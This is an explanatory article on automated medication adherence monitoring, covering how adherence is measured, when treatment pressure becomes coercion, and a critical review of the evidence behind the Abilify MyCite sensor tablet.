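# Automated medication adherence systems and the ethics of enforced compliance

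## How adherence is measured and when pressure becomes coercion

Medication adherence is the extent to which a person takes a medicine as agreed with a clinician. Older writing calls it "compliance", which implies obedience. In 2003 the World Health Organization moved away from that idea by defining adherence as behaviour that matches "agreed recommendations" from a healthcare provider, as Chapman and Chan recount in *Medication nonadherence* (2025). Under that definition, a patient who doesn't take a medicine they never agreed to is not simply failing to adhere.

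Automated adherence systems are devices and programs that prompt people to take their medicines, record whether they seem to have done so and, in many cases, pass the record to someone else. They include pill bottles with a chip in the cap, home dispensers, phone cameras, pills with a sensor inside and, more recently, conversational software. Health services and insurers are interested in them because missed doses are common and can cause serious harm. But people miss doses for very different reasons, which raises an ethical problem because the same device that helps someone who forgets can put pressure on someone who has decided to stop.

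### How common non-adherence is, and why people stop

The usual estimate is that 30% to 50% of patients do not take their medicines as prescribed. Chapman and Chan think this is too low, because most research measures only how regularly people take a treatment they have already started. About a fifth of patients never start. Of those who do, 30% to 50% do not follow the regimen as prescribed, and in some conditions 80% to 100% stop altogether over long follow-up. By contrast, *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cites a meta-analysis of 328 studies that put adherence at 79%.

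Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. One study that Chapman and Chan cite found that 61% of people with Parkinson's disease had refilled less than 80% of their medication over seven years. Another found that 38% of patients at an HIV clinic in Cameroon had missed at least one dose in the past month. These two rates aren't usefully comparable, and a rate reported without its period and cut-off means little.

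The reasons people don't take medicine as prescribed are easier to describe than to rank. Larsen, Karimi and colleagues surveyed 812 medicine users in Norway for *High Medication Non-Adherence Rates and its Drivers in the General Population* (2025), and 42% gave forgetfulness as a cause, 40% had felt better and 39% feared side effects. The team recruited mostly through Facebook and 91% of respondents were women, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. In the United States, cost is a major reason. KFF's *Public Views on Prescription Drug Costs* (2026), a poll of 1,343 adults, found that 43% had not taken medicine as prescribed in the past year because of the price, up from 31% three years earlier. Some had bought an over-the-counter substitute, but 27% had left a prescription unfilled and 19% had cut pills in half or skipped doses.

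Other people stop taking medication because they reject the treatment or the diagnosis behind it. Hunt and Georgiades (2026), in *Medication Non‐Adherence in First Episode Psychosis*, reviewed 76 studies of adherence in psychosis. The reasons patients gave for stopping included side effects, stigma, mistrust of clinicians, a wish for control over their own lives and the belief that they did not need the medicine. In pooled analyses that the review cites, about 53% of first-episode patients who discontinued medication relapsed, compared with 19% of those who continued.

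Researchers divide these causes into intentional and unintentional non-adherence. *Using Theory to Explore the Determinants of Medication Adherence* explains that in the first, the patient is able to take the medicine but decides not to, while in the second, the patient is willing but has a practical problem, such as poor memory or stiff hands. Cost can cause either kind, since some people cannot pay and others decide the medicine is not worth the money. How common each kind is also varies by illness. In *Understanding immunosuppression medication adherence in kidney transplant recipients*, 54% of about 300 recipients reported unintentional lapses and 14% reported intentional ones.

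Figures like these probably overstate forgetting, because "I forgot" is easier to tell a doctor than "I decided not to". For *When Is Forgetting Not Forgetting?*, researchers interviewed adults with cystic fibrosis whose nebulisers, the machines that turn their medicine into a mist, carried chips that logged each use. The researchers could compare what people said with what they did, and found that people used "forgetting" to describe choices as well as lapses. Gadkari and McHorney (2012), in *Unintentional non-adherence to chronic prescription medications*, had raised the same doubt with a survey that asked 24,017 adults about forgetting and about their beliefs on whether they needed the medicine.

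### What a reminder can do

A reminder may be all the help someone needs if they are willing to take their medicine but forget. Someone who has stopped because the tablets make them dizzy, or because they do not think they are ill, has not forgotten, and a reminder gives them no reason to start again. The evidence is broadly consistent with this. *Using the Behaviour Change Wheel and modified Delphi method*, a study of medicines for quitting smoking, cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which reminders reduced unintentional non-adherence, and recommends adding other strategies when non-adherence is intentional. In the cystic fibrosis interviews, people with low adherence found reminders unhelpful and easy to ignore.

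Large trials have found small effects. HCPLive's *ADHERE-ASCVD* describes a 2026 trial at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, in 20,604 patients who had let their statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) lapse. Within 14 days, 14.4% of those sent a text, email or portal message had collected a refill, compared with 12% of those sent nothing. By 28 days, the figures were 24.9% and 21.2%.

The earlier Nudge trial followed patients for longer. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *Nudge Pragmatic Trial Finds No Improvement in Adherence to Cardiovascular Medications* (2024), investigators texted patients who were late refilling heart medicines. The trial had 9,501 participants, including a comparison group. One version of the messages added a chatbot that asked about common obstacles. At three months, refill adherence was 5% higher in the message groups, according to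 slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute. At twelve months, the groups did not differ significantly in the share of days patients had medicine in hand, or in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. The investigators suspect that the effect of messages wears off. The messages may also have mostly sped up refills that patients would have made anyway. The published summaries do not separate patients who forgot from those who chose not to refill, so it is unclear from them which explanation is right.

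### What each measure observes

Asking patients is the oldest way to find out whether they take their medicine. Self-report is cheap, and it is the only method that also yields the patient's reasons. But it relies on patients remembering what they took, having understood the instructions, and being willing to disappoint the person asking. In the Norwegian survey, 96% of respondents believed that they largely followed their doctor's advice, yet 64% scored as poorly adherent. This gap overstates the problem, because two points on a scale of 111 were enough for a poor score. Chapman and Chan cite a US study that offers a firmer check. Among people who reported taking every dose of a drug that prevents HIV infection, urine tests pointed to missed doses in 12% to 15%.

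In a pill count, a nurse or researcher subtracts the tablets left in the bottle from the number supplied. The result shows how many tablets are gone, but not whether or when the patient took them. A patient can throw away leftover tablets before an appointment, and someone who swallowed a week's tablets on Sunday has the same count as someone who took them daily.

Refill records show that someone collected the medicine from a pharmacy. They are routine and cheap, and they are not biased by patients' wish to please the doctor. However, they don't show whether the patient took the medicine, and Chapman and Chan add that oversupply and differences in how long each prescription lasts distort them.

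An electronic lid logs the date and time of each opening. Chapman and Chan consider electronic monitors perhaps the closest to a gold standard for the timing of doses, but Alipour, Gabrielson and Patel (2020), in *Ingestible Sensors and Medication Adherence*, point out that a lid doesn't record whether the patient swallowed the medication. The log can overstate adherence if a patient opens the bottle and takes nothing, or understate it if a patient moves seven tablets into a weekly box on Monday and so appears to have missed six days.

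Video monitoring lets a health worker or a program check that a patient puts the medication in their mouth, either in a recording the patient makes or on a live call. A patient determined to avoid the drug can still hold a tablet in the cheek and spit it out later, and poor light or a bad camera angle can make a genuine dose look doubtful. The video also shows the room and anyone else in it.

An ingestible sensor is a tiny device that the patient swallows with the medicine. Stomach fluid activates it, and an adhesive patch on the skin picks up its signal and relays it to a phone. A signal is good evidence that the device reached the stomach. A missing signal is ambiguous because the patient may have skipped the dose or taken it without wearing the patch. In one small study, the system recorded 112 doses, compared with 134 by pill count.

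Blood tests measure the drug directly. *Enhancing Therapy Adherence* ranks direct tests as more accurate than self-report, refill records or pill counts, but also as invasive and costly. A single sample mostly reflects recent doses, so a patient who resumes the tablets a few days before the appointment may appear adherent. People also clear drugs at different speeds, so a low level can reflect a fast metabolism rather than missed doses.

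All of these measures are proxies for the patient's health, and even a perfect record of adherence does not show whether health improved. In research that Chapman and Chan cite, people who reliably took a placebo had about 0.56 times the odds of dying compared with people who did not, and for the real drug the figure was 0.55. Researchers call this the healthy adherer effect, because people who take their tablets regularly tend to look after themselves in other ways too. A comparison of adherent with non-adherent patients is therefore weak evidence of what the medicine did, and a device that raises adherence does not necessarily improve health. Chapman and Chan report that electronic monitors raised adherence by a large margin in a meta-analysis but did not always bring a clinical benefit.

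### The proportion of days covered

A health plan with a million members cannot count their pills, but it already holds their refill records. The standard way to turn those records into a score is the proportion of days covered, or PDC:

PDC = (days on which the patient had the medicine in hand ÷ days in the period) × 100%

If a patient collects a 30-day supply on day 1 of a 90-day period and another on day 41, the supplies cover days 1 to 30 and days 41 to 70. That is 60 of the 90 days, so the proportion of days covered (PDC) is 67%.

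That patient falls below the customary threshold of 80%. The Pharmacy Quality Alliance, a US body that writes quality measures, considers that most medicines have a reasonable chance of providing most of their benefit above this level. New Hampshire Medicaid's *Appendix V* gives 90% for HIV drugs. The evidence for a single cut-off is weaker than its wide use suggests. Chapman and Chan link the 80% figure to early work on blood pressure tablets and cite a later review in which thresholds ranged from 46% to 92%. The difference between 79% and 81% has little effect on the body, but it may greatly affect an insurer's finances where payment depends on the score.

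A more basic weakness is that the formula doesn't measure whether patients swallow their medicine, so a patient who collects every refill on time and throws it away scores 100%. A patient who stops on a doctor's advice, or who pays cash at a pharmacy outside the insurer's records, may score badly. The count also usually begins with the first fill. *Understanding measurement periods* (2022), a guide for US pharmacies, gives the example of a man who collects four 30-day supplies starting on 19 January and has 120 covered days out of 163 by the end of June, or 74%. Someone who never collects a first supply has no starting date and is not counted. Chapman and Chan cite a review of 33 studies in which 17% of patients with long-term conditions did not collect a newly prescribed medicine.

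### From persuasion to compulsion

When a record shows missed doses, someone has to decide how to respond. In 2008, the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked treatment pressures, meaning any influence used to get a person to accept treatment, in ascending order: persuasion, interpersonal leverage, inducement, threat and compulsion. They argue that a clinician needs a stronger justification for each step up.

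Valenti and Giacco (2022), in *Persuasion or coercion?*, examined how 227 mental health professionals in nine countries responded to invented cases. In one case, a clinician puts increasing pressure on a 30-year-old woman with bipolar disorder who is refusing medication. He begins with persuasion, explaining the evidence for the drug and the pattern of her past relapses. He then uses their relationship as interpersonal leverage, reminding her how long they have known each other and that he has always been there to help. As an inducement, he offers to drive her to a sale where she hopes to buy clothes for her daughters, provided she is reasonably well. Finally, he makes a threat, saying that her next visit with her daughters may have to be cancelled if she keeps refusing. The case stops short of compulsion, which would mean treating her under legal authority whether or not she agreed, rather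 than trying to change her decision as the other four kinds of pressure do.

The hardest distinction to draw is between an inducement and a threat, because the same sentence can be either, depending on what the person was already entitled to. An employer might tell a worker, "Come in on Saturday and I'll pay you £100." If the £100 is extra pay, this is an offer, and a worker who stays at home loses nothing. If it is last week's wages, the employer is threatening to keep money the worker has already earned.

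Szmukler and Appelbaum take this test from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who called the starting point a moral baseline. On this account, coercion means threatening to make a person who refuses worse off than they are entitled to be. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* (Hempeler et al., 2024) applies the test to a hospital ward where a professional tells a patient, "Please take your medication, or else you cannot leave the hospital." For a voluntary patient, who has the right to leave, this is a threat. For a patient whom a court has detained for six weeks, and who may go out early if they take the drug, it is an offer. Wertheimer added that the threat must leave no reasonable alternative, so a cashier who empties the till because someone threatens to take her sandwich has not been coerced.

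Wertheimer's test gives a clear answer only when the entitlement is clear, and much of the argument over conditional benefits is about what people are owed. In another of Valenti and Giacco's cases, a community team that has repeatedly saved a man from eviction says it will do so again only if he takes medication or attends a day centre. Valenti and Giacco class this as a threat. Wertheimer's test gives the same result if help with housing is part of the care he is owed, but if the help was a favour, the condition may be harsh without being coercive.

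Hempeler and colleagues raise a different objection. They imagine Alex, a man with schizophrenia, whom a psychiatrist gently urges to stay in hospital, though she has no legal grounds to hold him. He agrees because the room contains a bench like the one staff once strapped him to, and a guard sits outside the door. Although nobody has threatened him, Hempeler and colleagues argue that he was coerced, because he was justified in believing that refusing would make him worse off. Such beliefs are plausible. In a London study they cite of 100 recently admitted patients, two-thirds of the voluntary patients were unsure whether they were free to leave.

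Khalid and Brendel (2024), in *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment*, accept the general idea and ask whose belief counts as reasonable. A polite request to take an antipsychotic may sound like a suggestion to a wealthy patient who has only had voluntary care, and like an order to a poor patient with a history of forced admission. That makes the standard hard to apply, but it is not a reason to return to the simpler view, because an entitlement that patients do not know about gives them little protection. A clinician can often remove the doubt by telling patients plainly what will happen if they say no. The same applies to a device that reports missed doses to someone with the power to detain.

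### What valid consent requires

Consent to treatment is valid when the person has the relevant information, has the capacity to decide, decides voluntarily and remains free to withdraw. When the treatment includes monitoring, the information must cover not only the benefits, risks and alternatives but also who will see the record and what they will do after a missed dose.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular treatment decision. It depends on the decision rather than the diagnosis, so a person with psychosis may be able to decide about a blood pressure tablet but unable to decide about an antipsychotic that same week. Refusing a doctor's recommendation does not by itself show a lack of capacity.

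On the scale of pressures, honest persuasion leaves voluntariness intact and coercion destroys it. Inducements are more contentious, particularly when the person needs the money or the housing so badly that declining hardly feels possible. Freedom to withdraw means that patients can change their minds later without losing anything they were entitled to. For a monitored medicine, this includes being able to give up the monitor and keep the medicine. A patient may want the tablet but not the sensor, or welcome a reminder but object to a message to a relative, so clinicians need to ask about each separately.

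## An antipsychotic tablet that reports when it is swallowed

Abilify MyCite was an antipsychotic tablet with a sensor inside. The drug was aripiprazole, which the Japanese company Otsuka had long sold as Abilify, and the sensor came from Proteus Digital Health, a Californian start-up. US doctors could prescribe it to adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or, as an add-on treatment, major depression. It is the only digital antipsychotic the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, and Otsuka no longer sells it.

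### One dose, from the stomach to the web portal

The tablet contains a sensor about a millimetre across, with no battery. When a patient swallows the tablet, stomach fluid reacts with metals on the sensor's surface, and the reaction powers a faint electrical signal that carries a code for the drug and the tablet's strength. An adhesive patch on the patient's lower left rib cage picks up the signal and logs the time. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal Assessment report* (2020), the patch also records heart rate, step count, activity level and body angle.

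The patch sends this by Bluetooth to an app on her phone, which shows her the record and uploads it to a server. The clinicians treating her can then view it through one web portal, and any relatives or friends she has chosen can view it through another.

A dose is recorded only if every part of the system works. According to the official US prescribing information, reproduced in NDCList's *Abilify Mycite FDA Label*, patients should keep the patch on while showering and swimming, change it at least once a week and remove it for an MRI scan. They also need a working phone that has connected to the current patch. A signal can arrive late or not at all, so the label advises against using the system to track doses in real time or in an emergency.

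Nobody was required to monitor the data, and Otsuka's *Abilify Mycite Healthcare Provider Terms of Use and Privacy Notice* (2024) warned patients not to expect clinicians, relatives or friends to look at it or to know about changes in their health. Otsuka's *Abilify Mycite Consumer Terms of Use* (2024) let patients withhold particular data, or disconnect from a clinician or relative altogether, at any time. Sharing carried a small privacy risk because the system did not check email addresses. Otsuka's *Abilify Mycite Family Friends Terms of Use and Privacy Notice* (2024) acknowledged that a mistyped address could send a portal invitation to a stranger.

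Formally, the patient controlled who saw the record, and a missed dose led to a response only if someone chose to check the record and act on it. Clinics could make the monitoring stricter. In Otsuka's main trial, for example, investigators could set up notifications of missed doses. The right to disconnect also protects a patient less when their psychiatrist clearly wants the data, particularly if the patient's illness involves a fear of surveillance.

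### Approval in the United States and objections in Europe

Otsuka submitted its application to the FDA in June 2015. The agency turned it down in April 2016, as the two companies announced in *FDA Issues Complete Response Letter for Digital Medicine New Drug Application* (2016), and asked for more evidence of how the product would perform in ordinary use. Otsuka added a two-day simulation study in which participants dropped the tablets into a container instead of swallowing them. The FDA approved MyCite on 13 November 2017.

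The FDA's approval letter, reprinted in its *Approval Package* (2017), allowed the use of MyCite only "to track drug ingestion" in people taking aripiprazole for one of the listed conditions. Because the FDA had already approved aripiprazole itself in 2002, Otsuka only had to show that the sensor, patch and app worked. According to the label, the product had not been shown to improve patients' compliance. The studies that the FDA required after approval also examined usability, in patients aged 6 to 17.

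Citeline's *FDA Approves First Digital Pill* reported that Otsuka planned a slow launch, and warned that patients, doctors and insurers might take a while to be convinced.

Otsuka never obtained approval in Europe. It said it had run six exploratory trials and nine studies of how people handled the product, but it submitted only two of the trials. One tested a telephone support centre and the other whether people with schizophrenia could use the system. Both lasted eight weeks and neither had a comparison group.

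In March 2020, the European assessors concluded that they could not recommend approval. Several of their objections were technical. Laboratory tests had not shown that the new tablets dissolved the same way as ordinary Abilify, and the assessors wanted a tighter limit on the proportion of faulty sensors. They also asked about nitrosamines, a group of impurities that includes possible carcinogens. On clinical grounds, they objected that so few studies left "major uncertainties on the therapeutic benefit" of the system and too little information about its safety.

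Otsuka withdrew the application on 17 July 2020, according to EMA, so the regulator never issued a final refusal. The company wrote in its withdrawal letter that it could not fully address certain major objections "at this point in time".

The two agencies had much the same clinical evidence but judged it by different standards. The FDA accepted the claim that the sensor could record when tablets were swallowed, which the evidence roughly supported. The European assessors wanted to know how patients would benefit from being monitored, so a sensor that registered every tablet without changing anything else could meet the FDA's standard and still fail theirs.

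This distinction largely disappeared in public discussion. In 2019, researchers who had reviewed the evidence behind the US approval reported that they could find no randomised trial of the digital tablet. They found three uncontrolled studies, which included 174 patients in total and provided no data on remission or quality of life. They judged that 11 of the 14 scientific papers citing these studies, and 52 of 70 news stories about the approval, gave an unsupported impression of benefit. These judgements are partly subjective, although two people assessed each article independently. It is easier to verify that none of the 70 stories mentioned that the digital tablet had not been compared with the ordinary one.

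The same researchers suspected that Otsuka had commercial reasons for choosing this drug. Its US patent protection for aripiprazole had run out in 2015, and generic tablets cost about $20 a month, while MyCite cost almost $1,700. The researchers called this "digital evergreening", in which a company renews its monopoly on an old drug by adding a device to it. The device could still be useful, but it needed to do more than count tablets to justify a price about 85 times higher.

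### A trial that compared patients with their own past

Otsuka did try to show a health benefit. *Phase 3b Multicenter, Prospective, Open-label Trial* (Cohen, Skubiak and Hadzi Boskovic, 2022) reported a study that ran at 58 US sites from April 2019 to August 2020. Otsuka paid for the study and employed eight of the paper's ten authors. The study had a mirror-image design, which compares the same patients before and after they change treatment.

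The trial enrolled 277 adults with mild-to-moderate schizophrenia. All had been in a psychiatric hospital in the previous four years and had been prescribed ordinary oral antipsychotics for at least the previous six months. They used MyCite for three months, then could continue for another three or go back to standard treatment.

The main analysis covered 113 of the 277 participants. Eleven of them (9.7%) had been in a psychiatric hospital during the three-month comparison period before the trial, and none was admitted to one during their first three months on MyCite. The proportion of days covered (PDC) rose from 51.0% to 77.5% among the 162 participants with records for both periods.

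The trial had no control group, which is the most important of several reasons to doubt that the sensor caused these changes. If it did cause them, it was very effective.

People tend to join trials after things have gone badly. If a clinic enrolled people who had recently had severe back pain, many would feel better three months later whatever the clinic did, because back pain comes and goes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Schizophrenia also fluctuates. The entry rules required a past hospital stay, but participants also had to have only moderate symptoms at the start and be well enough to give consent and operate a phone, so hospital stays would probably have fallen whatever the treatment.

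On the same day, participants also began monthly visits to a research site and got a support line to call, and some switched to aripiprazole from another drug. The last five months of the trial fell in the first wave of Covid-19, when many people stayed away from hospitals. A control group on ordinary tablets, with the same visits over the same months, would have shown how much of the improvement came from these other factors.

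Research on long-acting antipsychotic injections suggests how far a mirror-image design can mislead. *The LAI–Oral Antipsychotic Efficacy–Effectiveness Paradox in Schizophrenia* (Stoychev, Begum and Nazar, 2026) compares findings from different kinds of study. In mirror-image studies, patients' risk of hospital admission was 57% lower after they switched from tablets to injections. In a meta-analysis of 21 randomised trials, people on injections had a 7% lower risk of relapse than people on tablets, a difference that chance could explain. Hospital admission and relapse are different outcomes, and people who volunteer for randomised trials may take their tablets unusually reliably, which would hide some of the benefit of an injection. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a mirror-image result for MyCite can't be taken at face value.

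### Who was left in the analysis

The way the 113 participants were selected makes the result even harder to interpret. To be included, participants had to complete the three-month visit or have at least 80% of their doses recorded by the system. Nine people who had left early qualified through their dose records. The rule excluded 164 participants, who were not a random selection. Someone who relapses in week six is likely to stop using the patch and miss the three-month visit, so the analysis would leave out their hospital stay.

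The results for all 277 participants suggest that this happened. Three people (1.1%) who had not been in hospital during the earlier comparison period were admitted in the first three months, and none of them was among the 113. The people who remained were also those most able to keep up with a demanding routine, which would tend to favour MyCite through the healthy adherer effect.

Cohen and colleagues also analysed the whole group and found a fall nearly as large, 8.3 percentage points over three months. This avoids the selection, but it depends on knowing what happened to people who left early, and 204 of the 277 participants did, after a median of 50 days. Otsuka's decision to end the trial accounted for 50 of them. Of the other 154, 50 chose to leave and the investigators lost touch with 46. The percentages still use all 277 people as the denominator, so someone who dropped out in week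 five and went into hospital in week ten would apparently count as having stayed out of hospital, unless the investigators heard about it.

In the full group, about 62 people had been in hospital only in the six months before the trial, and three only in the six months after it began. But participants used MyCite for an average of 73 days. At the old rate, about 25 of them would have gone into hospital in that time. By this rough calculation, less observation could account for well over half of the apparent fall, though not all of it.

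The six-month figures also contain a discrepancy. In the abstract, Cohen and colleagues report a reduction of 21.3 points for the selected group. In the results, they report 19.8 points for that group, which had shrunk to 86 people by then, and 21.3 points for all 277. The abstract appears to give the figure for all 277 as the selected group's. The difference is small. A more important problem is that, according to a note in their supplement, 17 of the 86 had gone back to ordinary oral antipsychotics, yet their months without a hospital stay still count towards the result for MyCite.

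### Adherence, symptoms and the early stop

The adherence result has a different weakness, which is that it compares PDCs calculated from different sources. Cohen and colleagues used pharmacy records for the months before the trial, but for the months on MyCite they used the supplies that participants picked up at the research site. Patients who had to attend a monthly appointment there, and received a month's tablets when they did, were almost certain to score better. The abstract describes the improvement of 26.5 points as a rise in "confirmed medication ingestion", but the calculation did not use the sensor's records. The figure shows that people collected more medicine. Only the sensor could detect swallowing, and it had no records from the "before" period, so it could not show whether swallowing had increased.

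Clinicians rated the participants' symptoms as better after three and six months. Participants' ratings of their quality of life, and of how able they felt to manage their health, did not change significantly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that patients may need more time to notice a benefit. Another possible explanation is that the clinicians expected a benefit, since they knew everyone was on the new system.

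Otsuka had planned for 200 people to complete three months, but it stopped the trial when an interim analysis crossed a threshold for success. Trials stopped early for good results tend to exaggerate effects, because those results are partly luck. Cohen and colleagues cite simulations in which this exaggeration was usually small, and it may be small here too. The early stop is a lesser concern than the lack of a control group, which biases the estimate. Having 200 people finish would have made the estimate more precise without reducing that bias.

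The dropout rate was high, but Cohen and colleagues point out that patients in a German study also stopped ordinary oral antipsychotics after a median of 50 days, compared with 216 days for injections. On that comparison, MyCite did no worse than other tablets at keeping people on treatment. Still, a device meant for people who struggle to keep taking tablets ought to do better. Cohen and colleagues think problems with the technology and the need to wear a patch continually may have driven some participants away.

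### Two attempts at a fairer comparison

Otsuka planned a study that would have addressed some of these problems, but terminated it after enrolling two people. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Trial to Measure the Difference in All-cause Hospitalizations*, the company intended to compare MyCite users with similar patients, identified from health insurance claims, who did not use the sensor over the same months. People who agree to swallow a sensor may differ from those who don't in ways that insurers don't record, so matching could not have made the groups alike in every respect. The design would still have been considerably better than comparing patients with their own past.

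*Digital Medicine System in Veterans With Severe Mental Illness* (Gonzales, Okusaga and colleagues, 2022) reports the only randomised comparison between MyCite and usual care in this body of evidence. The small trial took place at two hospitals of the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former military personnel. The researchers randomised 26 clinicians, so that each clinician's patients received either MyCite or their usual aripiprazole. The MyCite group had 21 patients and the usual care group had 25.

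| Refill adherence (PDC) | MyCite | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 82% | 86% |
| First 6 months | 75% | 82% |

The MyCite group did slightly worse at both points, but with so few patients the gap could easily be due to chance. The study was also a poor test for the patients the product was supposed to help most. More than half of the participants had major depression, and only eight had schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder. Gonzales and colleagues excluded anyone whose PDC had been below 20% in the previous six months. Adherence under usual care was already above the customary 80% threshold, which left little room for improvement. The study closed early at the sponsor's request.

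The veterans' study does provide a check on the mirror-image result. It used the same measure of adherence for both groups over the same period, and the rise of 26.5 points did not reappear. A larger trial, which nobody ran, might have found a modest benefit, or one confined to people with worse adherence.

In interviews, some patients said the system had helped them take their medicine. Others described patches that lost their connection or irritated their skin, and five of the 21 had stopped within three months because of the irritation. Clinicians liked the idea of an objective record but found it hard to fit the web portal into their working day, and the portal was the main way the data could have changed anyone's treatment.

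Gonzales and colleagues also calculated a PDC of 85% for the period in which patients were using MyCite, which excludes any time after a patient gave up on the device. Stoychev and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that such systems are acceptable and feasible, without mentioning that the usual care group had similar scores.

### What a blank entry means

The most recent study of the technology examined whether people can use it, rather than whether it helps them. *Usability of digital medicine systems in patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder* (Kishimoto, Takano and colleagues, 2026) followed 30 Japanese outpatients for eight weeks. The patients joined in 2020 and 2021, but the study was published in October 2026. Some of its authors work for Otsuka.

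The team put a placebo tablet containing a sensor into a capsule with the patient's usual antipsychotic, which could be any of five drugs, instead of using MyCite tablets. The monitoring therefore does not depend on a particular brand of aripiprazole, which weakens the case for paying a high price for a combined tablet.

Patients had three weeks of training and then five weeks with minimal help. They wore the patch for 93.2% of the study period if breaks shorter than three hours are ignored, or 91.6% if only breaks shorter than 20 minutes are ignored. By the end, 29 of the 30 could put on a new patch and connect it to the phone by themselves. Seventeen patients reported side effects, mostly itching and rashes from the patch, and nearly all were mild.

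These are good results from an unusually favourable group. The patients had stable, mild illness, and before the study they had reported taking 98% of their medicine. Kishimoto and colleagues describe an earlier US study of 67 people in which patients wore the patch for 70.7% of the time, the system recorded 59.4% of doses and more than a quarter dropped out. The Japanese figures show fairly well what willing and organised patients can manage, but they are a poor guide to how the system would perform in someone a clinic wants to monitor because it does not trust them to take their tablets.

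Patients reported taking 99.1% of their capsules, but the server recorded 89.9%. The gap of about one dose in ten could mean that patients missed doses without admitting it, that the system failed to record doses they had swallowed, or both. Kishimoto and colleagues note that some patients might have taken a capsule while not wearing a patch. Explaining the gap would require a further check, such as a blood test or a nurse watching each dose.

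A clinic using such a system would face the same uncertainty about every blank entry. In a hypothetical example, a patient takes 95 of 100 doses, and the system detects 90% of the doses she takes. It records 85.5 doses and shows the other 14.5 as missed, although she swallowed 9.5 of those. About two-thirds of the doses marked as missed were therefore taken (9.5 ÷ 14.5 = 66%).

The proportion depends heavily on the patient:

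| Doses taken out of 100 | Detection rate | Taken but not detected | Really missed | Total flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90% | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 66% |
| 80 | 90% | 8 | 20 | 28 | 29% |
| 50 | 90% | 5 | 50 | 55 | 9% |
| 95 | 98% | 1.9 | 5 | 6.9 | 28% |

With the same equipment, most flags are correct for a patient who takes half her doses, but most are wrong for a patient who takes nearly all of them. False accusations therefore fall mainly on patients who take their tablets reliably. If a nurse rings such a patient after every flag, the patient may come to resent the calls, or doubt her own memory and take a second tablet. The nurse may learn to ignore the flags, including the five that are real.

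Waiting for two blank days in a row would help somewhat. If detection failures happened independently, about 43% of two-day gaps for this patient would still contain no missed dose. But a patch that came off on Monday may still be off on Tuesday, so the failures are unlikely to be independent and the actual figure could be higher.

Improving the detection rate helps more, but even at 98%, more than a quarter of the flags would be false (last row of the table). A blank in the record is a reason to ask the patient what happened, but it would be a weak basis for changing the dose, alarming a relative or sending someone to the patient's home.

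### The end of sales

Proteus, the company behind the sensor, failed before the European application did. MobiHealthNews reported that Proteus and Otsuka had ended their partnership, with Otsuka continuing to work on serious mental illness while Proteus turned to cancer and infectious disease. Proteus also cut jobs, many held by staff who had worked on the joint product. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2020, and Otsuka bought its technology that summer.

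Otsuka continued MyCite for several more years and was still updating its terms of use in May 2024. TheraRadar's *ABILIFY MYCITE KIT*, an entry in a commercial drug database, listed the product as discontinued by late March 2026, so sales probably ended between those dates. Stoychev and colleagues confirm that Otsuka discontinued it but give neither a date nor a reason.

Otsuka's decision does not imply that MyCite was found to be dangerous. *US postmarketed drug removals* distinguishes between a withdrawal, in which the FDA removes a drug's approval because of serious safety or efficacy problems, and a discontinuation, in which the manufacturer stops selling it, often for business reasons. MyCite's price, the cheap generic alternative and the lack of evidence that it improved adherence would all have made it hard to sell, but Otsuka has not publicly linked them to the decision.

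Stoychev and colleagues still see a use for ingestible sensors in research. Trials that compare antipsychotic injections with tablets have a persistent weakness, because researchers know the injected patients received their drug but can only guess whether the others took theirs. Sensors could show how many tablets people had swallowed. Volunteers would agree to wear the patch for the length of the trial, and a lost signal would add some error to an average instead of prompting a call to a patient who had done nothing wrong.

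## Whether a patient who denies being ill can consent to a sensor

Most people who used MyCite in Otsuka's trials were well enough to consent and operate a phone. Consent is harder for someone who does not believe he is ill, which psychiatrists call poor insight, during a psychotic episode. Rahman (2019) works through such a case in *Should Trackable Pill Technologies Be Used to Facilitate Adherence Among Patients Without Insight?* The patient, Mr A, is fictional, so his story illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how real patients react.

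### Mr A and the microprocessor

Mr A is 43 and has schizophrenia. Police bring him to an emergency department after he threatens to harm himself while holding a knife. He hears voices warning him to avoid people, and he believes that a microprocessor in his right wrist grows warm when the government turns it on. He once cut the wrist to get the device out, and surgeons had to repair his tendons and blood vessels.

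The hospital admits him against his will because he is at risk of serious self-harm. But he is willing to take medication, and aripiprazole tablets steadied him during his last admission. A trainee psychiatrist considers giving him the version with a sensor. Colleagues worry that the sensor would damage his trust in them and might lead him to hurt himself again.

Rahman recommends starting with whether the patient has the capacity to decide about antipsychotics. The patient must understand the facts, reason about them, and appreciate his own situation and the consequences of his choice. Poor insight mainly threatens appreciation, but Rahman does not equate it with incapacity. A man might say, "I'm not ill, but every time I stop these tablets I end up in hospital, and I don't want that." He rejects the diagnosis but may understand enough about what the tablets do for him to decide.

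If the patient has capacity but poor insight, the clinicians decide whether he needs closer supervision, such as pill counts or a long-acting injection. Rahman would consider a sensor only after carefully assessing the patient's symptoms, and warns against it for someone who feels threatened and might act on the fear. The clinicians then judge capacity to decide about the sensor on a sliding scale, so a patient who refuses a low-risk, high-benefit sensor has to show better reasoning than one who accepts it. If they later want to admit the patient or switch him to an injection because of the data, they should explain this to him and let him consent or refuse.

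Mr A's team judges that he cannot reason well about the benefits and risks of a trackable pill, and does not tell him about it. He consents to a long-acting injection of aripiprazole instead. The team considers offering the trackable pill once he is stable, but decides against it because he has relapsed repeatedly and there is little evidence that the pill works.

The conclusion is sensible, but it depends less on capacity than it appears to, because the sensor would have been wrong for Mr A even if he had reasoned about it perfectly. Doctors do not have to offer a treatment that is a bad choice for the patient, whether or not he can consent to it. If incapacity were the only reason to withhold the sensor, the team would need to explain why Mr A could agree to an injection that stays in his body for weeks but not to a patch he could peel off. The explanation might be that a patient can have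 capacity for one decision and not another, and Mr A's delusion is about hidden electronics rather than drugs.

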